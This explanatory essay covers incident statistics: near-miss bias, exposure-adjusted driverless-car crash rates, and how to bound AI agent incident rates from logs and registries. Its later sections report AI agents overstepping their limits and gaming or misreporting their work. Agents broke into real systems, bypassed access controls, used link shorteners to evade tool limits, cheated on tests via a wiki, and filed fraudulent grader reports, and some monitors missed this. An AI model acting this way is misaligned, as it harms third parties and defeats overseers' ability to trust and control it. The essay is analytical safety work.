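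Some reassurance after a lucky escape is reasonable. If engineers know almost nothing about how often a fault leads to disaster, and start by treating every probability as equally likely, one escape should lower their estimate from 50 to 33 percent. But if they have already seen 100 cases of the fault, 40 of which ended in disaster, one more escape should lower it only from 40 to 39.6 percent. Engineers go wrong when they let a memorable escape outweigh data that already include many escapes.

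The same researchers, with Matthew Cronin, later extended the finding to natural disasters. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes studies of flood insurance and hurricane evacuation in which people who had experienced near misses took fewer precautions. Professional risk experts did this as well as the general public, so expertise alone may not protect the people who decide on an agent's permissions from the same effect.

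The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Schneier (2015) quotes this result in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. AIHA's *interpreting near misses* explains the researchers' two labels. A near miss seems "resilient" if people think they did a good job of preventing the accident, and "vulnerable" if they think only luck prevented it. People can interpret the same near miss differently. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, which used responses from 298 people recruited online, treats the tendency towards either interpretation as a measurable psychological trait.

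Treating a near miss as evidence of resilience can be correct and still mislead. The Therac-20's circuits did prevent overdoses, so a blown fuse showed that the machine's protection worked, but it was also evidence that the software would be dangerous in a machine without those circuits. Similarly, if a reviewer stops an agent from deleting live data, that is a reason to keep the reviewer and evidence against letting the agent delete data without review.

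Most of these findings come from one small group of researchers, and people may choose differently in an experiment than they would at work. Dillon-Merrill (2020) writes in *How near misses* that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act, because they interpret the same facts according to their own near misses. The PreventionWeb version adds that researchers still need to study which experience dominates when people who have had resilient near misses make decisions with people who have had vulnerable ones.

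## What automated driving shows about adjusting for exposure

Driverless cars have far more crashes to learn from than Concorde did, and researchers have spent years working out how to compare their record fairly with human driving. Driving suits this work well. Companies can count exposure in miles, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required them to report crashes since 2021. The cars also started in restricted areas, so anyone judging them had to deal with sheltered records from the beginning. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It added freeways only in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

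Counting incidents without adjusting for mileage would give the wrong impression of automated driving. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that autonomous vehicles in the US had 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Their mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million, so the number of incidents nearly doubled while the rate fell by over 40 percent. The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork, because the paper scales up Waymo's miles using the average of two estimates of the company's market share, 49 and 68 percent. Using only one of them would put the 2025 rate at about 4.3 or 7.4, both below the 2024 rate.

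### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the number of miles without a death, n, must satisfy

3/n = 1.09 / 100,000,000, which gives n ≈ 275 million miles

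A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still have 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, and only a 22 percent chance of passing this test by having none. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some claims about deaths and injuries would take hundreds of billions of miles to support. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them.

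### Tesla's miles between crashes

From 2018 to 2022, Tesla published the average number of miles between crashes with its Autopilot system on and off. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay alert. Tesla's figures implied that cars crashed 43 percent less often per mile with Autopilot on than with only basic safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

Drivers use Autopilot more on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile, and this alone can make the crash rate much lower with Autopilot than without it. Suppose cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on freeways and 0.6 times on other roads, and Autopilot has no effect. If 90 percent of miles driven with Autopilot and 40 percent of miles driven without it are on freeways, the crash rates will be 0.24 with Autopilot and 0.44 without it, so Autopilot will seem to prevent 45 percent of crashes.

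In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Noah Goodall (2023) corrected for this with data from a study of how people drove the same model of car. Adjusting for road type shrank the 43 percent reduction to 10 percent. He also used surveys of Tesla owners to adjust for driver age, which raised Tesla's reported crash rates by 11 percent. The age adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with other cars, but he couldn't complete that comparison because Tesla hadn't made clear how severe a crash had to be to count.

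Even the remaining 10 percent may not be an effect of Autopilot. Drivers choose when to turn it on, and they may prefer good weather and light traffic, which would again be confounding by indication. Outsiders also depend on the categories Tesla chooses. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories.

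### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injury crashes are several hundred times as common as deaths, so a company can learn about them from far fewer miles. Waymo publishes a regular comparison of its injury and airbag crashes with those of human drivers. It works as follows:

1. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it has to file with NHTSA. It includes only driving without a human driver, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.
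2. For the human side, it takes police crash records and mileage data from the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its comparison covers, which leaves out freeways.
3. It matches the outcomes. Companies have to report even minor scrapes that human drivers rarely report, so Waymo compares injuries and airbag deployments instead. It also counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers collide after 100 miles each, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same vehicle rate, but would look twice as dangerous next to the human crash rate.
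4. It divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drive there. This is reweighting by operating profile, applied to the human drivers.
5. It corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so the true number is 1/0.68, or about 1.47 times the recorded number. Waymo applies this correction only to the figure for all injuries.

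Skipping the third step can make a comparison meaningless. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for US drivers. But the paper warns that its incident count includes near misses and software faults from several jurisdictions, while its mileage covers only California.

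By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

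The intervals are based on about 3, 80 and 183 Waymo crashes, which are the counts the published figures imply. They treat the human crash rates as exact and account only for chance. With this much mileage, choices about method can affect the results more than chance does. For example, without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent, which is outside the interval.

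The averages also hide large differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

### Outcomes still too rare to judge

At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Instead, it cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause, but they don't cover any new kinds that driverless cars might cause.

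Some results for single cities are also weaker than they look. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, its cars drove 67 million miles without such a crash, which puts the upper bound on their crash rate at 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, they drove only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate in Atlanta, they would still have had about a 15 percent chance of having no serious-injury crashes.

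### Criticisms and replies

Waymo supplies the crash reports and mileage data behind these results, and its employees did much of the research. The company replies that journals have peer-reviewed its methods, that anyone can download the data, and that NHTSA can investigate gaps in its reporting.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, made an independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human record, whereas the IIHS researchers removed from the companies' records any crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported. Of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024, they judged that only 22 percent would probably have been reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these reportable crashes, in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's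 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 95 percent interval for the 68 percent reduction is roughly 60 to 76 percent, again treating the human rate as exact.

IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. It couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. Its results also varied more between cities. In San Francisco it found only 35 percent fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35 percent figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco seems real, but its size is uncertain.

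Other people file insurance claims, so claims depend less on what the company decides to report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a 25.3-million-mile study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

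Another criticism is that the cars have driven only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's reweighting makes the comparison with human drivers fairer by comparing both in the same places, but it can't show how the cars would do elsewhere. For example, none of the cities in the data gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

Critics also think the human benchmark is too easy to beat. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers. A car that only matched the average would be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be valuable, but says nobody has good data on how many miles they drive, so it uses a model of an attentive driver in simulations instead.

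Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for help in confusing situations, so some people question whether they are really autonomous. Waymo replies that this help was always part of the design and that outside auditors found its remote help programme follows good industry practice. The crash rates describe the cars and these workers together. Waymo couldn't use them to predict what would happen if the same number of workers looked after ten times as many cars.

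Waymo's cars also drive empty between passengers, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. The company answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. The reductions in airbag crashes and injury crashes are similar, which supports its view that empty cars explain little of the reduction in injury crashes.

The comparison also combines miles from many software versions, because splitting them up would leave too little data on each. If a new version were worse than the last, the average might therefore not show it for a while. Waymo partly acknowledges this weakness and relies on separate tests to decide whether each version is ready for release.

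### New cities and freeways

Waymo's crash results held up as it expanded to more cities. It reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 170 million miles. The figure was the same after 220 million miles, in a June 2026 update that included Atlanta for the first time, and again after 271 million. More than a third of the 271 million miles came in the first half of 2026, so a large deterioration would have shown up in the figure.

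| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Human drivers' injury crash rate varies more than threefold between cities, but Waymo's varies much less. Applying the 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles to Atlanta would have predicted about 2.3 injury crashes per million miles, almost three times Waymo's actual rate there. Waymo's Los Angeles crash rate would have been a good prediction, but nobody could have known beforehand whether the rate or the percentage reduction would carry over. Early results from a new city can also mislead. IIHS found that Waymo had 4 percent more crashes than human drivers in Austin, but the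 sample was small and ended in 2024.

Waymo's freeway service went much worse. Waymo's researchers had published separate human benchmarks for freeways three months before the service opened (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), but its cars have not yet driven enough freeway miles to compare crash rates. Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that the cars had 13 incidents in freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. The company kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a software update.

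After freeway service resumed, Waymo had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one case, three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

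The 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so none would count in Waymo's crash rates. The regulator acted on near misses, with good reason, because construction workers were in those zones. Without the freeway mileage, though, outsiders can't tell how often a car enters a closed lane or whether human drivers do so less often.

Waymo's cars have also broken traffic rules on ordinary streets without crashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes them driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. Most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had fully installed a fix in November 2025. Atlanta and Austin are also the two newest cities in the table, where Waymo reports over 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

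### Which steps work for software agents

Operators of software agents can copy much of Waymo's method. They can compare the agent with people who do the same kinds of task on the same systems, weight the human incident rate by the agent's mix of tasks, and define an incident the same way for both. They can also correct for unreported incidents, but they would have to find out whose incidents are reported less often. Employees may fix their own mistakes without reporting them, and an agent's log may record every action but go unread. Auditing a random sample of tasks done by people and by the agent would give a rough answer.

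Agents have no natural unit of exposure like the mile. One task might be correcting a typo and the next moving a database. Counting actions doesn't solve this, because the number of actions depends on how the agent works. If one agent takes 50 actions per task and another takes 200, and both cause one incident per 1,000 tasks, the second has a quarter of the first one's incident rate per action. Operators can avoid this by counting opportunities for a particular kind of harm, such as deletions, payments or messages to customers, but this gives a rate for each kind of harm rather than a single figure for safety.

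Researchers can compare the mix of incident types even when they have no measure of exposure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. If one type of crash declines faster than crashes overall, its share will fall. The same comparison could show whether wrong deletions make up a larger share of agents' incidents than of people's, but it couldn't show whether agents or people have fewer incidents.

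The lack of a human benchmark is harder to work around. Police reports and traffic surveys already covered human driving when driverless cars arrived. Few companies are likely to know how often their employees delete the wrong file or pay the wrong supplier, let alone how many deletions and payments they make in total. An operator that wants this benchmark should start recording both before the agent takes over any work. If it waits, the agent will probably have taken the easy tasks, and the employees' incident rate will reflect the hard ones left to them.

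## What records of deployed AI agents count and what they miss

Nobody publishes a figure for AI agents equivalent to vehicle mileage, but developers can count some of what their models do. The smallest unit they log is the tool call, a single request to run a command, read a file or send a message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made using Claude models.

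### A million mostly reversible actions

The researchers had Claude classify the calls. It judged that 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and that 73 percent had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible, like sending an email to a customer. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the work before they release it.

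People probably supervised less of the agents' work than the figures suggest. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, its "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. When an agent is only moderating a customer's message, for instance, the message can look like an instruction from a user. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But some of Anthropic's customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

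Anthropic also couldn't tell real work from tests. It suspects that many of the riskiest calls, such as attempts to steal credentials, were security evaluations, and it doesn't know whether the financial trades that agents ordered took place. So the labels may overstate the share of calls that could have harmed someone.

Humans seemed to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who trust the agent more. So operators may not always reserve autonomy for easy tasks. If complex tasks are also more hazardous, comparing these customers' incident rates without accounting for complexity would make autonomy look more dangerous than it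 is. An operator has to check its own logs to find out whether such a comparison overstates or understates the danger of autonomy.

### One clean result, four denominators

The study measured exposure and did not count incidents. Suppose someone had checked all 998,481 calls and found no incidents. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the incident rate would be 3 per million calls. But if every incident must involve an irreversible call, only about 8,000 of the calls (1 in 125) provide evidence, and the upper bound is 3.8 per 10,000 irreversible calls, which is 125 times as high.

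Both bounds are correct, but they lead to different plans. An operator whose agent makes 1,000 irreversible calls a month would have to allow for an incident about every three months. If the operator mistakenly used the bound for all calls, it would allow for only one every 28 years.

The table adds two other denominators, sessions and hazard opportunities. A hazard opportunity is an occasion when a harmful mistake was a real possibility, such as when an agent told to delete an old folder finds two with almost the same name. The table assumes that the calls made up complete sessions of 50 calls each and that 1 in 20 irreversible calls was a hazard opportunity. Both numbers are invented.

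| Denominator | Number | Upper bound with no incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 998,481 | 0.03 per 10,000 |
| Sessions | about 20,000 | 1.5 per 10,000 |
| Irreversible calls | about 8,000 | 3.8 per 10,000 |
| Hazard opportunities | about 400 | 75 per 10,000 |

Tool calls are the easiest to count, but calls within one session are far from independent. An agent that has mistaken a live database for a copy will probably keep making that mistake until the session ends. Sessions are closer to independent, but they vary widely in length. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (the time from when Claude starts working until it stops) lasts about 45 seconds, while the longest 1 in 1,000 last over 45 minutes. For other companies' agents, Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same session, so it couldn't calculate a rate per session.

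Counting only irreversible calls gets closer to the potential for harm, but there are so few of them that small labelling errors can distort the count. If Claude had wrongly labelled just 0.4 percent of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 would actually be reversible, and the upper bound would double. This denominator also leaves out calls that do harm without changing anything, such as reading medical records without permission. Hazard opportunities are the best basis for predicting what happens when the work changes, because an operator can count how many the new work will bring. They are also the hardest to count, because someone has to record even the occasions when the agent chose the right folder.

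An agent's incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real organisations' systems in six of the roughly 141,000 test runs reviewed in July, or about 1 in 23,500. After the company found a seventh run and widened its search to 481 million transcripts, the rate was about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, including training exercises and logs of helper agents, where a break-in was much less likely, not because the agents had become safer. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs in UK government tests that deliberately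 gave it internet access.

An operator that wants to drop its approval step needs to know how many irreversible calls had no human involvement, which the February study doesn't report. If human involvement were equally common for all calls, there would be about 2,200 such calls, and zero incidents would give an upper bound of 1.4 per 1,000 on the incident rate. If people had approved every irreversible call, there would be none, and the million calls would provide no direct evidence about irreversible actions without approval.

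### The "deployment overhang"

The study also found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble and step in.

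Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. As part of its evidence, it reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Even the longest Claude Code turns are much shorter, but Anthropic acknowledges that the two durations aren't comparable, because METR measured how long a person would need and Anthropic measured how long Claude ran.

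The higher success rate could also reflect which tasks people chose. Staff who have used an agent for months know what it does well, and they can give it more of those tasks and describe them better. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity, but tasks within a level can still differ widely in how well they suit the agent. The models also improved during this period, so better task selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the usage data can't show how much each contributed.

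Selection may also explain some of the rise in automatic approval. Suppose a quarter of new users are confident and approve everything automatically in half their sessions, while the rest are cautious and do so in a tenth of theirs. The average for new users is 20 percent. If cautious users tend to give up early, so that three quarters of those who reach 750 sessions are confident, the average at that point is 40 percent, even though nobody changed their habits.

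A more basic problem is that success rates are a poor measure of rare harm. An agent can complete twice as many difficult tasks and still delete the wrong files once in 10,000 sessions. METR's estimate describes tasks on which the model fails half the time. That failure rate may be acceptable for a draft that someone will check, but not for a payment. The overhang may exist only for work where failures do little harm.

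Interruptions can't substitute for a count of near misses. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A user who isn't watching can't interrupt, so a session without interruptions may have gone well or may have been unsupervised.

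The study's best evidence for allowing more autonomy may be how often Claude stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Stopping at the right moments would make hazardous actions less likely, but Anthropic says it can't be sure Claude does this.

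### Why a registry can't give an incident rate

Public registries count incidents but not the total number of agent runs. For the Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. In 92 of these, an AI system failed without any attacker involved. That would be about one failure per million runs if the world's agents had completed 100 million runs over the period covered, or one per billion if they had completed 100 billion. Either rate would be too low by an unknown factor, because the registry contains only failures that somebody made public.

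The records that become public depend heavily on who is looking for problems. Actual harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real attacks or of failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records from security researchers who reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack. The overall share involving harm, 38 percent, therefore mostly reflects how many records of each kind there are. Harm occurred in 24 percent of the main sample, the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Leaving out one security research site raises this to 31 percent, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

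The same problem affects the apparently strong link between autonomy and harm. The last column, calculated from the registry's published counts, gives the share of records that describe real attacks or failures instead of research findings.

| Autonomy in the event | Records | Involved actual harm | Real attacks or failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Acts only with approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
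| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% |

The two percentage columns rise almost together. When Kumar and colleagues standardised the full catalogue to the same mix of disclosure routes at every level, the shares with harm became 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, and the trend disappeared.

Autonomy may still be harmful. If autonomous agents fail more often in real use, they will have more records of real failures, and standardising by disclosure route will remove that effect. Kumar and colleagues say their adjustment is not causal, and the figure for agents that need approval depends on a few records. Without exposure data, neither the raw trend nor the flat one shows whether autonomy makes agents fail more often.

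The registry's convention is to give a whole campaign one record, regardless of how many people it affects. The registry also contains little about safeguards that worked, since people seldom report them. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources lack information on how the safeguards performed. NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has the same basic limitation, and NASA warns users not to estimate the total frequency of events from its reports. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it.

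Comparing companies by incident counts would penalise the ones that publish most. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the 24 cases from public sources come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it releases with new models, and the other 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. A ranking based on these counts would make Anthropic's models appear seven times as incident-prone as OpenAI's, and other companies' models appear to have had no incidents. The list includes a warning that much more severe cases may exist that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

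Registries are more useful for finding gaps in tests. One record is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, although 487 records can't be used to estimate how often it does. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in something the agent reads. A perfect score on InjecAgent would therefore be no evidence about the 92 failures that involved no attacker, including destructive commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish.

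### Records that changed when someone searched the logs

Developers can search their own transcripts, and in 2026 such searches found incidents missing from some records that had looked clean. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic started its own review two days later and had identified three incidents by the following day. Evidence of them had been in its logs since as early as April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected the intrusions.

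OpenAI's list grew in a similar way. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A month later its disclosure page listed 19 cases, as Forlini reported. Most were from May or June, but OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months afterwards. At the end of June, the public record for those two months would have looked much cleaner.

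| What the agents did | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests | April 2026 onwards | Anthropic found it in late July |
| Filled a German wiki with posts | From mid-May | Outside researchers published it in early September |
| Breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The government learned of it in September |
| Paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | OpenAI found it in September |

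The dates for the Medicare breach come from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so a national government had to wait to hear about the breach.

The wiki case shows that a company can discover an incident without disclosing it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had turned the site into a message board where they shared tips on cheating on tests OpenAI was giving them. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks.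 OpenAI said it chose not to publish the case because it resembled ones the company had already shared. It also said the industry had no standard for such disclosures. Under the registry's rules, the 17,000 posts would probably count as one record.

The automated systems that check agents' work can also fail to record a problem. In one of OpenAI's June cases, a model bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Forlini writes that the AI grader scoring the task didn't consistently flag this and marked some of the responses correct. In the newest of the 19 cases, from 6 October, an agent working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

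Mills (2026) reported a much larger figure in *Scoop* in September, citing unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. These included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm, so many are closer to near misses than to incidents. They could show how often agents attempt hazardous actions, but only if we knew the total number of runs or transcripts they came from. If there were 30,000 episodes, the rate would be 3 percent in a million test runs but about 1 in 16,000 in 481 million transcripts. Mills's sources say the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, which leaves either rate possible.

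The number of incidents also depends on how severe an event must be to count. Anthropic's September search found no other incidents as severe as the first four. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of less severe behaviour. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says those identified so far had minimal impact, and it withheld details to protect the organisations. The two reports are consistent, but it would be wrong to summarise the September search as having found nothing.

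Adding such cases together can hide how they differ. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped the 2026 incidents together although they involved different failures. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude used a connection someone had left open by mistake. Closing the connection would have prevented only the second kind of failure.

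The explanation for an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. An operator that had read only the first report might have fixed the network settings and continued to trust the model.

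Many of these cases come from tests and training, which limits what they can reveal about customers' agents. Anthropic argues that the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that its released models have safeguards that were switched off in the tests. Both points are reasonable, but developers find most problems where they can search most freely, and they have less access to customers' work. In the February study, privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used an AI model to search real conversations for signs that something had gone wrong, and found some misbehaviour that users apparently hadn't noticed. Customers' agents may have clean records partly because developers search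 their work less.

### Adjusting a clean record for missed and late discoveries

If people record only a share r of incidents, the chance of a recorded incident on any one task is r × p, where p is the true incident rate. By the rule of three, a clean record of n tasks then gives

upper bound ≈ 3 / (r × n)

In the example with 8,000 irreversible calls, the upper bound of 3.8 per 10,000 rises to 7.5 if people notice half of all incidents, and to 38 if they notice a tenth. If r, the share of incidents noticed, could be zero, there is no upper bound. The formula also assumes that every incident is equally likely to be noticed. If a monitor, like the one that accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation, always misses one kind of incident, r is zero for that kind however well the monitor does on average.

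One way to estimate r is to search for incidents twice. If the searches are independent, the share of the second search's incidents that the first also found estimates the first search's chance of finding an incident. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents that its wider search later identified, which gives 75 percent. With only four incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 percent. Even this range is probably optimistic, because the searches weren't independent and may have missed the same incidents. Kumar and colleagues give a similar reason for not using duplicate reports to estimate how many incidents their registry lacks.

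Monitoring software flags possible incidents, so its counts need correcting for both false alarms and missed incidents. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. Suppose the monitor raises 500 flags, reviewers confirm 100 of them, and tests with planted problems show that it catches half. The best estimate is then 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 incidents.

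Better detection can also make a safer agent look worse. After its 2026 incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. If such a change raises the share of incidents noticed from 20 to 80 percent while the true incident rate halves, the recorded number will double. In a survey by Sinch, which sells messaging services to businesses, 74 percent of all firms surveyed reported rolling back an AI agent, compared with 81 percent of those with mature guardrails. These firms may notice more problems, but they may also give their agents riskier work or have built the guardrails after a rollback. This vendor survey is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat few rollbacks as a sign of safety.

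Delays in discovering incidents matter most for recent work. Suppose half of all incidents come to light within two months, half of the remainder within the next two, and so on. An agent has done 10,000 tasks a month for six months with no recorded incident. Because of the delays, its 60,000 tasks provide only as much evidence as about 35,000 fully checked ones, and the upper bound on its incident rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 11,600. The latest month provides only as much evidence as about 1,600 fully checked tasks. If the provider replaced the model at the start of that month, the operator can rule out only incident rates above about 1 in 530 for the new version. Ignoring the delays would put that bound at 1 in 3,300.

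## What controlled experiments show when agents meet the same hazards

Deployment logs reflect both how an agent behaves and which tasks people chose to give it. Controlled experiments can separate the two by giving every agent the same tasks. Each agent then has the same opportunities to go wrong, and agents that work alone don't get easier tasks. Researchers also log every action, so they depend less on someone noticing a problem.

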